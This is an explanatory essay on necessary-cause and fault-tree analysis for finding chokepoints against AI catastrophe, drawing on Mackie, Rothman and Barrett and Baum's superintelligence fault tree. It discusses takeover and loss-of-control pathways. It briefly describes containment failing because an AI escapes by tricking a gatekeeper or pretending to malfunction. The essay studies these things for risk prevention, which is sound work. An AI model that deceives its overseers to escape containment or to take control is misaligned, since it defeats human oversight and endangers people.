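# Finding chokepoints in AI risk pathways through necessary-cause analysis

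## What the method looks for

Necessary-cause analysis is a way of choosing where to intervene against a disaster that could come about by several routes. The analyst lists the combinations of conditions that could produce the disaster, then looks for a condition that appears in all of them. Preventing that condition blocks every route on the list. Engineers built the tools for missiles and nuclear reactors, and AI risk researchers have since borrowed them. Here the disaster is an AI catastrophe, meaning roughly harm on a global scale, up to human extinction, in which advanced AI plays an essential part.

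Nobody knows which route an AI catastrophe would take, and researchers classify the possible routes differently. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort the ways AI could bring about the death of all or almost all humans by who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or no one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) collects many rival schemes. One has four categories (malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs), while another has two, decisive and accumulative. The routes also differ in how they start and how fast they unfold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that human misuse may begin with a system that works as intended. A gradual loss of human power, by contrast, may build up through dependence on AI, without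 a single decisive incident.

Experts also disagree about how likely the risks are. One example is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a synthesis of the evidence for policymakers, describes this risk as "unusually ambiguous" and reports that some experts find it implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. Better testing may narrow this disagreement, but it hasn't yet. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the present evidence as weak, attributes this to immature tests, and adds that weak evidence doesn't show the risk is low.

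Money, skilled people and political attention are scarce, and a separate defence against every scenario would use a lot of all three. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that most work on catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative, which makes it hard to use for deciding which protective measures should come first.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

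A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it. A condition or set of conditions is sufficient if the outcome must happen once it holds.

Consider a bath that overflows. Four things matter: the tap keeps running (T), a sponge covers the overflow hole near the rim (S), the plug is in (P), and hair clogs the drain (C). On this account of baths a running tap is necessary. It isn't sufficient, because with the drain open the water simply runs away. The combination of T, S and P is sufficient, given enough time, yet the bath could also overflow without it, since hair can do the plug's job. In symbols:

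overflow = T AND S AND (P OR C)

Engineers draw such a formula as a fault tree. The outcome, or top event, is at the top. The basic events, which the analyst does not break down further, are at the bottom, and logic gates connect the two. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, while an OR gate's output occurs if any of them does. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a guide for aircraft designers, gives a rule for choosing between them. The analyst uses OR if an event would by itself cause the event above it, and otherwise works out what is necessary and sufficient for the event above and joins those things with AND.

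Multiplying out the formula for the bath gives two combinations, {T, S, P} and {T, S, C}. Each is a minimal cut set, meaning that its basic events together bring about the top event, but would not be enough if any one were removed. T and S appear in both sets. P and C appear in one each because either can substitute for the other, so pulling out the plug doesn't help if the drain has clogged.

A chokepoint is a condition that belongs to every minimal cut set and that someone can in practice control. The tap and the sponge both qualify. Gravity also belongs to every way of flooding a bathroom floor, but nobody can switch it off. Turning off the water to the whole house is feasible, but then nobody could take a bath. Similarly, "advanced AI exists" is by definition a necessary condition of an AI catastrophe, but removing it would mean giving up the technology. The interesting candidates are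 narrower. Compute controls, which are rules that limit, monitor or deny access to the chips and data centres behind AI, rest on the idea that large amounts of computing power might be one of them.

A map may also have no chokepoint. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, Rausand (2005) works through a fire-water system with two pumps, one engine that drives both of them, and one valve. The top event is that no water comes out. It has three minimal cut sets: the valve fails, the engine fails, or both pumps fail. These sets have no member in common, so no single repair guarantees water. The valve, the engine and at least one pump must all work.

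Engineers usually use "redundancy" to mean a spare, such as a second pump, that keeps the system going when one part breaks. In the analysis of a catastrophe, it means that several routes lead to the top event, so blocking one leaves the others open.

### Why a shared condition is worth finding

If an outcome requires some condition, it cannot happen without that condition. Using this inference only requires knowing what the routes to the outcome have in common, not which route events would have taken or every detail of any one route.

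Suppose that any AI catastrophe would come by exactly one of five routes, with probabilities p₁ to p₅. A defence that closes only the third route reduces the total risk by p₃, which might be most of the total or almost none of it. If a defence instead removes a condition that all five routes need, it eliminates the whole risk, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅, however that risk is divided among the routes. Two forecasters who disagree about which route is most likely should therefore agree about the value of the second defence, provided they agree that all five routes need the condition and that the defence works.

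Critch and Tsimerman remark that human survival requires preventing all five pathways in their taxonomy. This is a tautology, as they say, but it matters in practice because someone who defends against each pathway separately must succeed five times, while someone who finds a condition that all five share may need to succeed only once.

A condition that four of the five routes need can still be worth blocking, because only the risk from the fifth route would then remain. But the value of blocking it depends on how likely the fifth route is, and the experts disagree on that kind of question.

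Fault trees suit this search because an analyst can convert one into a success tree, which lists conditions that, if met, guarantee that the undesired event will not occur. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a manual written for NASA by Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), describes the success tree as the logical complement of the fault tree. For the bath, any one of three conditions would be enough: the tap is off, the overflow hole is clear, or the drain is free of both plug and hair.

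### Where the method comes from

The reasoning behind fault trees predates the diagrams themselves. John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that what people call the cause of an event is usually just one of a set of conditions, and that the same kind of effect can have several different causes. J. L. Mackie made this idea precise in 1965 with the INUS condition, a necessary part of a combination of conditions that is sufficient for an effect, where other combinations could also produce that effect. Engineers arrived at a similar structure while working out how to keep the Minuteman nuclear missile from launching by accident. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* credits the concept to a safety study that Bell Telephone Laboratories completed in September 1962, and Ericson (1999) names H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell as the developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory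 Commission (NRC) then adopted the technique for nuclear power stations. For the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology traced thousands of possible accident paths, in what Jackson and colleagues call the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree whose top event was a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans.

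### Substitutes and missing routes

The reactor study gives a good example of a shared condition. The NRC team held that a large release of radioactivity can occur only if the reactor fuel melts, so it could concentrate on the physical processes that melt fuel and screen accident paths accordingly.

The word "only" in that claim needed some support, because used fuel stored at the site is also highly radioactive. The team set it aside because it judged accidental releases from storage to be unlikely and comparatively small, so the claim of necessity depended on a judgement about how much another route mattered. Preventing fuel melting also took several separate safety systems, because melting could happen in more than one way. The coolant might escape and the emergency cooling then fail, or a disturbance might require a shutdown and either the shutdown system or the systems that carry away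 the remaining heat might fail. Melting therefore sat halfway up the tree, with an OR gate beneath it. Anyone who analyses AI risk in broad terms faces the same problem. "Humans lose control" may well describe every route to an AI takeover without identifying anything that someone could directly act on.

A more basic worry is that the map may leave something out. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a fault tree covers only the faults that its analyst considers realistic. In the bath example, one omission is enough to misidentify the chokepoints. If someone fills the tub nearly to the rim and turns off the tap, and two adults then climb in, water pours over the edge because the overflow hole can't carry it away fast enough. This happens with the tap shut and no sponge present, so neither T nor S is necessary. Once the map includes this route, no single basic event belongs to every minimal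 cut set, so there are no chokepoints left. The routes still share a stopped drain, but either of two things can cause it.

The reactor team admitted that it could not prove it had considered every accident sequence. The NRC's outside reviewers, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), went further in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, calling mathematical completeness impossible for such trees. In their view, the analyst needs to show with reasonable assurance that the omissions are small. That standard works for an estimate of total risk, since leaving out a route that carries one per cent of the risk makes the estimate one per cent too low. But if that route doesn't need a given condition, the claim that every route needs it is false. Blocking the condition would still remove the other ninety-nine per cent of the risk, so the policy could be justified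 anyway. Someone would first have to show that the missing route is small, which can't be deduced from the logic of necessity.

The history of the reactor study gives some reason to trust the structure of a fault tree more than its numbers. Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound but the study's error margins greatly understated, and the Commission disavowed the executive summary. Two months later, an accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor. The study had already identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short account by the agency's historian Tom Wellock. Lewis and colleagues had also advised that where data are too thin for probabilities, the method can still reveal the structure of accident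 sequences, so long as the analyst is open about the limits of what is known.

AI is harder to analyze this way than a reactor. The reactor team could draw on known physics and more than twenty years of work on reactor accidents. Jackson and colleagues note that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but that this does not hold for the most advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings. More data would not remove another difference. Reactor parts don't adapt to a fix, but a government or company that loses access to something it wants will look for a substitute, and a capable AI system might too. A condition that was necessary when the analyst drew the map can therefore stop being necessary because somebody blocked it.

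### The steps of an analysis

The steps follow the usual engineering order up to and including the ranking of candidates. The later steps go beyond the usual checklist because people react to being blocked.

1. Choose a sense of "cause". Everyday speech tends to pick out one culprit, while prevention calls for whole combinations of conditions.
2. Define the outcome. Rausand asks for the what, the where and the when of a top event, for example a fire, in a particular reactor vessel, during normal operation. A vague catastrophe has no definite list of causes.
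3. Map the routes. Work backwards from the outcome, asking at each level what would immediately bring about the event above, and stop at conditions that need no further breakdown.
4. Compute the minimal cut sets and the minimal blocking sets. A minimal blocking set is a smallest combination of basic events whose prevention rules out the top event. The first map of the bath has three: {T}, {S} and {P, C}.
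5. Rank the candidates by probability. Some routes are far likelier than others, and some conditions are much easier to suppress.
6. Test whether each leading candidate is really necessary, by trying hard to construct a route that does without it.
7. Look for substitutes, including those that people would develop only after somebody had blocked the original.
8. Choose the measures: a single one if a chokepoint has survived the tests, and otherwise a set that covers the remaining routes between them.

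## Deciding what counts as a cause: Mackie's INUS conditions

A fire breaks out in a house, and investigators conclude that a short circuit caused it. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) asked what they mean by that. They can't mean that the short circuit was necessary for the fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. They also can't mean that it was sufficient, because it would not have started a fire if nothing flammable had been nearby or if there had been a good sprinkler in the right spot.

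Mackie's answer is that the short circuit was one part of a combination. Let A be the short circuit, B the presence of flammable material and C the absence of a suitably placed sprinkler. Together these are sufficient for a fire, and none of them is redundant, since any two without the third would not be enough. Mackie calls such a combination a minimal sufficient condition, which is the philosopher's counterpart of the engineer's minimal cut set. Other combinations could also burn the house. DEF might be the oil stove and whatever has to go with it, and GHI an arsonist with petrol and an opportunity. The full list gives a formula in which letters side by side mean AND:

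fire = ABC or DEF or GHI or ...

If the list is complete and fires never start without some sufficient cause, the whole formula is necessary and sufficient for the fire. The short circuit is then an Insufficient but Necessary part of an Unnecessary but Sufficient condition (INUS).

For the general definition, Mackie writes X for everything that goes with A in its combination (here BC) and Y for all the other combinations. A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y,

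(AX or Y) is necessary and sufficient for P,

while A alone is not sufficient for P and neither is X alone. The requirement on X ensures that A contributes something. In the bath that overflows, the plug is an INUS condition: A is the plug, X is the running tap with the sponge over the overflow hole, and Y is the same tap and sponge with hair in the drain.

Saying that A caused P on a particular occasion usually requires that A was at least an INUS condition of P, that A and X were both present, and that every combination in Y without A was absent. The last requirement is why fire investigators look for signs of arson even after they have found the burnt wire. Mackie says "at least" to allow for simpler cases, such as when A is sufficient by itself or AX is the only combination.

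People can know that something is an INUS condition without knowing X or Y. They know that sweets cause tooth decay, for example, but nobody can list all the other factors involved (X) or all the other ways in which teeth decay (Y). Mackie calls such knowledge "gappy" and explains how a single good comparison can supply it. If blue litmus paper turns red when someone dips it into a liquid, and nothing else relevant changes, the dipping must belong to at least one sufficient combination. We still don't know what else might turn the paper red.

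That gap is harmless for most purposes, but a researcher looking for chokepoints has to close it. Finding one combination that contains A is enough to show that A is a cause, but showing that A is a chokepoint requires ruling out every combination in Y that lacks it. Good experimental evidence that a condition contributes to a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the disaster requires it.

### Necessary conditions and replaceable ones

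The definition allows A to appear in Y as well. If A belongs to every minimal sufficient condition, it is necessary for the result, and Mackie still calls it an INUS condition. The yellow fever virus is an example. The virus alone doesn't guarantee the disease, because people who have recovered from it or been vaccinated are immune, but no one gets yellow fever without the virus. Mackie observes that people ordinarily call the virus *the* cause of yellow fever, but say only that sweets cause tooth decay. A chokepoint, like the virus, is necessary for its outcome but not sufficient alone.

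At the other extreme, an INUS condition may be replaceable. The "necessary" in the acronym means only that A is non-redundant within AX, so X without A would not be sufficient. Some other factor K might do the same job, in which case KX is sufficient too. For example, hair in the drain could replace the plug in the bath. Michael Scriven, whom Mackie quotes, wrote that in such cases "there remains a ghost of necessity", because the result still requires at least one of a set of possible factors.

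The label "INUS condition" therefore covers both the virus, whose removal would end the disease, and the plug, whose removal may achieve nothing. Anyone who wants to act on a claim that a factor is a cause of some harm has to find out how much of that harm removing the factor would prevent.

Knowing why a condition isn't necessary also helps a planner decide what to block. If K can replace A, the combinations AX and KX both include X, so the planner can block X instead. For example, a planner who can't keep the drain clear can shut the tap. The short circuit is different because arson may require neither faulty wiring nor any of the conditions that accompany it, so blocking more parts of the electrical route wouldn't stop an arsonist.

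### The causal field

Mackie considers the question "What causes influenza?" incomplete. Someone asking it may want to know what distinguishes people who catch influenza from everyone else, in which case the virus is part of the answer. Or they may want to know why only some people exposed to the virus fall ill. The virus can't be the answer to that, because all of them were exposed. Mackie's term for the background against which someone looks for a cause is the "causal field." In the first case, the field is human beings in general, and in the second it is human beings where the virus is present. A condition is necessary or sufficient only relative to a causal field.

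Mackie thought it was generally arbitrary whether a feature is treated as part of the causal field or as a condition, though it can't be both at once. The choice matters for prevention because whatever goes into the field drops off the list of things to change. Suppose an analyst takes it as given that companies will keep building larger data centres. The analyst then can't count computing power among the causes of an AI catastrophe, and will look to safety techniques or security instead. Another analyst, who takes the safety techniques as fixed, may arrive at computing power, and neither has made a logical mistake. The safest practice is to put into the field only what nobody could change or would be willing to change, and to write down what has been put there.

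The field also limits how far a finding applies. If A is necessary for P in field F, then A is present in every case of P within F, but nothing follows about cases outside F. The first map of the bath had an unstated field, and the case of two adults climbing into a nearly full tub fell outside it. Mackie says that a medical researcher who studies influenza in humans may fairly ignore evidence about rats. Someone planning for the next twenty years is less free to ignore what lies outside the field, because conditions can change until the field no longer covers them.

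### Necessary for a past event

Accident investigators often report that some failure was necessary for the accident. Mackie makes this idea precise by calling a factor *necessary post factum* if it belongs to every minimal sufficient condition that was present on that occasion. He gives an example from cricket. A team's wicket-keeper, the fielder who stands behind the batsman to catch the ball, is also one of its best batsmen. An injury keeps him out of the second innings, and his substitute behind the wicket drops a vital catch. Missing his batting or dropping the catch would each have been enough to lose the match, so neither was necessary. But the injury led to both, and without it the team would have won, so the injury was necessary post factum.

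This condition differs from a chokepoint because it covers only the combinations that were present. Teams also lose because they bowl badly. If the bowlers did well that day, bad bowling did not contribute to the defeat, but it may in the next match. Keeping the wicket-keeper fit is valuable because it guards against two routes to defeat, but it doesn't guarantee that the team will avoid defeat in future. A chokepoint would have to belong to every combination that could produce the outcome, including those that have never occurred. Similarly, even if every AI incident so far had depended on the same failure, a catastrophe could happen without it.

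A condition can even be necessary post factum when removing it would not have prevented the event it helped to cause. Smith and Jones commit a crime on behalf of a criminal organisation. Had they not done so, the head of the organisation would have sent others. Let A be the actions of Smith and Jones, X whatever else they needed, and Z the boss's readiness to send replacements. Then:

crime = (A and X) or (not A and Z)

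Both X and Z were in place. Since Smith and Jones did act, "A and X" was the only combination present in full, and A was necessary post factum. But arresting them the day before would have changed only who committed the crime, because it would have supplied "not A", the only missing part of the second combination. To prevent the crime, the police would have had to stop Smith and Jones and keep the boss from replacing them. Mackie remarks in passing that the existence of the organisation might count as a deeper cause, and it is surely the better target for the police.

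### Two meanings of "jointly necessary"

Suppose someone claims that American and Chinese AI companies are jointly necessary for a catastrophe. This could mean that a catastrophe requires both, perhaps because only a race between them would lead either to cut corners. In that case, restraint by one country's companies would be enough to prevent it. Or it could mean that a catastrophe requires at least one of them, since nobody else has the means, so both countries' companies would have to hold back to prevent it.

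In symbols, with an arrow for "requires":

- P → (A and B): every condition in the set must hold, so blocking any one of them prevents P.
- P → (A or B): at least one condition in the set must hold, so preventing P means blocking them all.

In the bath, the tap and the sponge fit the first pattern, and the plug and the hair fit the second.

An analyst needs the "at least one" reading to handle overdetermination, in which two causes both operate and each is enough on its own. Suppose two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment. If either soldier had not fired, the other's bullet would still have killed him. An analyst who tests conditions one at a time will therefore find that neither shot was necessary, and might absurdly drop the shooting from the explanation of the death. Mackie's solution is that the disjunction was necessary post factum, meaning that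 at least one of the two shots had to hit. Ordinary usage is unclear about whether either bullet should be called the cause, and Mackie is content to leave that undecided. Whatever the answer, saving the prisoner would require preventing both shots.

A search for chokepoints therefore has to cover sets of conditions as well as single ones. Baumgartner, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, writes out the logic for an effect with three minimal sufficient conditions of three factors each. The effect fails to occur when at least one factor is missing from each condition. If all nine factors are different, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to choose one from each condition. If a single factor belongs to all three conditions, its absence alone prevents the effect.

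### Rothman's component causes

Epidemiologists use almost the same scheme to work out how much disease a measure could prevent. Kenneth Rothman set it out in his 1976 article *Causes*, drawing each sufficient cause as a pie and each component cause as a slice. A person falls ill when a pie is complete, and a component that appears in every pie is a necessary cause.

Suppose that a disease has three pies, which between them produce 100 cases a year:

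| Sufficient cause | Components | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| First pie | A, B, C | 50 |
| Second pie | A, D | 30 |
| Third pie | D, E | 20 |

The share of cases that a component accounts for is the share that would not have happened without it. That is 80 per cent for A, 50 per cent each for B, C and D, and 20 per cent for E. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a case counts once for each of its components. Each case from the first pie, for example, counts towards A, B and C, since removing any one of them would have prevented it. The total is 250 per cent because a case has 2.5 components on average.

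In phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most dietary protein, and its build-up damages the brain. The damage requires both the faulty gene and phenylalanine in food, so genes and diet each account for 100 per cent of it. Doctors can't change the gene, but they can prevent most of the harm with a diet low in phenylalanine.

Arguments about risk often misread these shares. If human error accounts for 70 per cent of some kind of accident, better equipment may still prevent more than 30 per cent. A planner also can't work out how many cases a programme would prevent by adding up the shares of the components it would block. In the table, blocking B and C prevents 50 cases, not 100, because they belong to the same pie. Blocking A and D prevents all 100, although their shares add up to 130 per cent. A has a share of 80 per cent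 but isn't necessary, because the third pie doesn't include it.

The calculation assumes that each case has only one complete pie and that no other is about to be completed. If some patients had two complete pies, like the man with two bullets in his heart, removing a slice from only one pie would not have saved them, and the shares would overstate what blocking a single component would achieve.

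### Objections, and which ones matter for prevention

Philosophers who wanted a complete account of causation heavily criticized Mackie's theory. Some of its problems matter less to a planner, who doesn't need a complete account.

The most practical objection is that Mackie's definition can count one effect of a common cause as a cause of another. In a standard example, factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock and workers in London then go home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains how the hooters satisfy the definition. If the Manchester hooters sound, and nothing has set them off at the wrong time, it must be five o'clock. Together with the usual arrangements in London, these conditions are sufficient for the Londoners to leave, and the sounding of the Manchester hooters is a non-redundant part of them. But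 silencing the hooters would not keep the Londoners at work. Mackie accepted that his theory was at best incomplete on this point.

Baumgartner, in *A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation*, traces the trouble to a half-finished simplification. Mackie removes redundant factors from each combination but doesn't remove redundant combinations from the list. Let M be the Manchester hooters, D anything that sets them off at the wrong time, F five o'clock, and E any other reason for the Londoners to leave. Taking the London arrangements as given:

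Londoners leave = (M and not D) or F or E

Whenever "M and not D" holds, F also holds, so "F or E" already covers every case. The hooters' combination is therefore redundant, and M does not count as a cause.

This only works if someone has thought of F. If the analysis leaves out five o'clock, the hooters still count as a cause. Baumgartner therefore requires that a cause remain non-redundant however far one sensibly extends the set of factors. Baumgartner and Falk later argued in *Boolean difference-making* that regularity theories, including Mackie's, had still overlooked another kind of redundancy.

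A by-product that always accompanies a necessary condition will also be present in every disaster, so an analyst could mistake it for a target for prevention. If every yellow fever patient had caught the virus from a mosquito, and every bite itched, every case would include an itch. By a crude test, the itch would count as necessary, and someone might recommend anti-itch cream to prevent the disease. An analyst should therefore ask of any candidate what would happen if someone removed it and left everything else as it was.

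Other replies add knowledge of how things work to the theory. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, requires each step from the conditions to the effect to correspond to a real causal influence, which rules out the hooters because no sound travels from Manchester to London. The philosophers Andreas and Günther likewise take the direction from cause to effect as given. They argue that Baumgartner can't always avoid this assumption, because his method of finding the direction needs at least two alternative causes for every effect. Applying his theory to a particular case requires a complete description, which may contain an effect with only one cause. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to define causation purely in terms of regularities, but it matters little to an engineer, who already has to know what acts on what to draw a fault tree.

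Philosophers have given preemption, in which one cause acts before a backup can, far more attention than planners need to. In one of Strevens's examples, a prince breaks a jar with a cannonball while the sultan's mother stands by to break it if he fails. The jar would have broken without the prince, so a simple test of what would have happened otherwise implies that he was not a cause. Strevens argues that Mackie's definition correctly counts the prince's throw as a cause, because the throw, the clear path and the position of the jar are all facts that together guarantee the breakage. No such set of facts exists for the sultan's mother, because she never threw. By 1974 Mackie had taken the opposite view of such cases and denied that Smith and Jones were a cause of the outcome, a concession that Strevens considers unnecessary.

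All this matters for blame, but it makes hardly any difference to protecting the jar, because both throwers have to be stopped whether the second one throws at the same time or waits. As Andreas and Günther point out, the same regularity, "the effect occurs if and only if C or A does", can fit both a case of overdetermination and a case of preemption. The backup may leave no trace, which should worry a planner. The pieces of the jar are evidence of the prince's throw but not of the woman who was ready to throw next, so a history of past disasters will tend to understate the number of routes to disaster.

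A related puzzle concerns how to judge a safety measure afterwards. Andreas and Günther discuss a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote into a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the person who drinks it survives. The survival is no evidence that the antidote prevented anything, but adding it may still have been a sensible precaution if the bodyguard had reason to expect poison.

Finally, Mackie assumes that some condition is both necessary and sufficient for the result, and Strevens and Baumgartner also consider only deterministic causes in their replies. Many real causes only make their effects more likely. A short circuit beside flammable material, with no sprinkler, might start a fire nine times out of ten. Such conditions aren't sufficient for their effects, but they can still be necessary. If a catastrophe can't happen without A, removing A brings its probability to zero,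 even if chance affects the other steps.

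## Defining the catastrophe and mapping the routes to it

Two analysts can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about what an AI catastrophe requires, because they define it differently. For their fault tree, Barrett and Baum assume that a catastrophe requires a superintelligent AI both to take control of the world and to use that control to do enormous harm, so a takeover by an AI that then treats people well doesn't count. Anyone who considers losing control a catastrophe in itself would drop the harm requirement. Giving the AI safe goals would rule out the catastrophe as Barrett and Baum define it, but not under this wider definition, because a well-meaning AI might still take over.

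Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, also leave mere loss of control out of the top event. They count as catastrophes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a world where people can no longer make meaningful choices. If AI systems held political power but left people a good deal of freedom in their private lives, humanity would have survived by their definition. They also set a demanding time frame of a few thousand years. A fifty-year ban on dangerous AI would rule out a catastrophe within those fifty years, but over three thousand years it would only delay one.

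Widening the top event never adds necessary conditions and often removes some. Any condition necessary for "takeover or misuse" is also necessary for takeover, but a condition necessary for takeover may not be necessary for misuse. The table compares three outcomes that people may mean by "AI catastrophe".

| Top event | What every route needs | What a route can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover by one AI system | An AI that can overpower humanity and has goals that lead it to do so | A person who intends the harm |
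| Misuse by people | Someone who intends mass harm, and an AI that can supply the means | An AI that has goals of its own or escapes control |
| Gradual loss of control | Dependence on AI that has become too deep to reverse | A single dominant system, or anyone who intends the outcome |

The AI's goals could be a chokepoint for takeover but not for misuse, because a terrorist could use an AI that faithfully does what its user wants. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies, rather than whether a system goes rogue. Nielsen also argues that much of the work on aligning AI with human intentions speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If so, a measure that closes routes to takeover could open routes to misuse. The three outcomes have little in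 common except highly capable AI, so an analyst who wants to cover them all has to either look at how such AI comes to exist or analyse each outcome separately.

The choice of background conditions, which Mackie calls the causal field, matters in the same way. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the fault tree to compare Nick Bostrom's and Ben Goertzel's views on containment and the AI's goals. For convenience, it therefore sets the probabilities of three other conditions to 1: superintelligence is possible, someone builds an AI that can grow into it, and nothing deters it. In that calculation, only containing the AI or giving it better goals can reduce the risk. Preventing its creation is excluded, although Baum and colleagues think its creation is by no means guaranteed. The simplification is reasonable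 for comparing two researchers' views but would be a poor starting point for choosing a policy.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum built their tree, which they call ASI-PATH (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), around a scenario with five steps:

1. Humans create a *seed AI*, which can improve its own hardware or software.
2. Each improved AI makes a still better one. This process is the *takeoff*.
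3. The takeoff produces one or more superintelligences.
4. A superintelligence gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let it dominate the world completely.
5. It uses this advantage to cause a global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

They derive six conditions that must all hold for this scenario to occur. They also link five kinds of intervention to particular parts of the tree, but note that these links are only illustrative.

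| Condition | Interventions attached |
|---|---|
| A takeoff to superintelligence is possible | None |
| Someone creates a seed AI | Review boards for risky research |
| Containment fails | Review boards, enhancement of human abilities, confinement, enforcement by other AIs |
| Humans fail to make the AI's goals safe | Support for safety research |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | None |
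| Nothing deters the AI | None |

Containment here means anything that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage. Confinement is the kind that designers build into the system, for example by cutting it off from the outside world or letting it only answer questions. Society can also contain an AI from outside, by using other AIs to hold it in check or by enhancing people's abilities, perhaps with brain-computer interfaces, to keep up with it.

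An AI could meet the conditions about goals without being malicious. The researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a machine whose only goal was to play good chess might hoard the world's resources to improve its game. Some researchers think a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative on its own, so the tree has a separate condition for an AI that corrects its own goals. Others, including Bostrom, doubt this. He also argues that an AI with a decisive advantage would be impossible to deter.

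Since only AND gates join the six conditions, Baum and colleagues calculate the probability of catastrophe as a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Strictly, each factor should be the probability of its condition given that the earlier ones hold. Reducing any factor to zero eliminates the risk from this scenario, but not all six conditions are chokepoints. No policy can change whether a takeoff is possible, and a superintelligence's views about its own goals, or about threats, may be nearly as hard to influence. That leaves the creation of a seed AI, containment and human efforts at goal safety as possible chokepoints, and each of these can be broken down much further.

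### The ways to create a seed AI

Barrett and Baum place several alternatives under "seed AI is created", joined by an OR gate. An AI of new design might be an *artificial general intelligence*, with roughly human ability or better in all respects, which might even emerge from a network of simpler AIs. It might instead be a specialist that is worse than people at most things but very good at AI research, or a partial copy of the human brain. A complete copy, known as whole brain emulation, is another possibility. There are seven routes, counting the "other" boxes at each level.

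Whole brain emulation requires three steps: scanning a brain in sufficient detail, translating the scan into a digital representation, and running the result as a simulation. A ban on such scans would therefore close this route but leave the other six open. Review boards also leave gaps. Barrett and Baum suggest that boards might do more about partial copies of the brain, which could require large dedicated projects, than about an AI that emerges from existing networks such as the internet. A board might also overlook secret projects, and a national board might have no authority over research abroad.

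Three of the seven routes are labelled "other": other general intelligence, other new designs and other seed AI. These categories make the list formally complete, but nobody can work out what an unspecified route would need, or guard against it. The 2016 tree has no branch for systems trained on enormous quantities of text, which dominate AI today. One that could start a takeoff would have to go under "other general intelligence" or among the specialists in AI research. A policymaker in 2016 would therefore not have learned from the tree that controls on large data centres might affect these systems.

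The choice of scenario can also leave out a route. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, draw a simpler tree in which humans either build a superintelligence directly or build a seed AI that turns itself into one, so a seed AI is no longer necessary. The two trees are consistent because the larger one covers only catastrophes from recursive self-improvement. But someone who forgot this restriction could conclude that a ban on self-improving AI would prevent every superintelligence catastrophe, when it would leave the direct route open.

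### What hangs on a single gate

Barrett and Baum describe the gate beneath "containment fails" in two incompatible ways. They first write that containment fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* the containment of the superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, which they present as a restatement, they write that an AI gains its decisive advantage if it takes off *and* nothing contains the resulting superintelligence.

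The "and" version fits Baum and colleagues' definitions better. They define containment as preventing a decisive advantage "either by limiting recursive self-improvement" or by restraining the superintelligence afterwards, so containment fails only if both measures fail. If an AI took off but remained securely confined, it would have no decisive advantage, and containment would have worked.

The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate changes both which failures a planner has to prevent and how likely containment is to fail overall. In the tree, takeoff limits can fail in six ways, through a fast or a slow takeoff driven by more hardware, better hardware or better software. Containment of the superintelligence can fail in two ways, because developers might not attempt it or because the AI might escape, perhaps by tricking a gatekeeper or pretending to malfunction. With an AND gate, a planner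 who can reliably prevent the last two failures doesn't need to prevent the other six, whereas with an OR gate the planner has to prevent all eight. If takeoff limits and superintelligence containment each had an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the chance that containment fails overall would be 25 per cent with an AND gate and 75 per cent with an OR gate.

Elsewhere in the tree, Barrett and Baum deliberately label two gates "AND/OR?" because nobody knows which combination of measures would be enough to make an AI's goals safe. Designers could build four kinds of measure into the seed AI: safe goals, stability of those goals, openness to further training, and anything else that might help. People could also take measures during the takeoff, such as rewarding good behaviour.

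One of the open gates joins the four built-in measures. Keeping the AI open to training might be enough without the other three, if its goals can then be corrected later. The gate would then be an AND, because all four measures would have to fail for the built-in protection to fail. But safe goals may be useless if they don't remain stable. In the extreme case, the AI needs all four measures, and the gate is an OR because any one failure would defeat the protection. The same question applies to the other open gate, which joins the built-in measures with measures taken during the takeoff. Safe design might be enough by itself, or it might also need continued training.

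An example with invented numbers shows how much the answer matters. Suppose each of the four built-in measures fails with probability one half, the measures taken during takeoff also fail with probability one half, and all these failures are independent.

| Among the built-in measures | Between built-in and takeoff measures | Chance that goal safety fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | Either kind is enough | 3% |
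| All four must work | Either kind is enough | 47% |
| Any one is enough | Both kinds must work | 53% |
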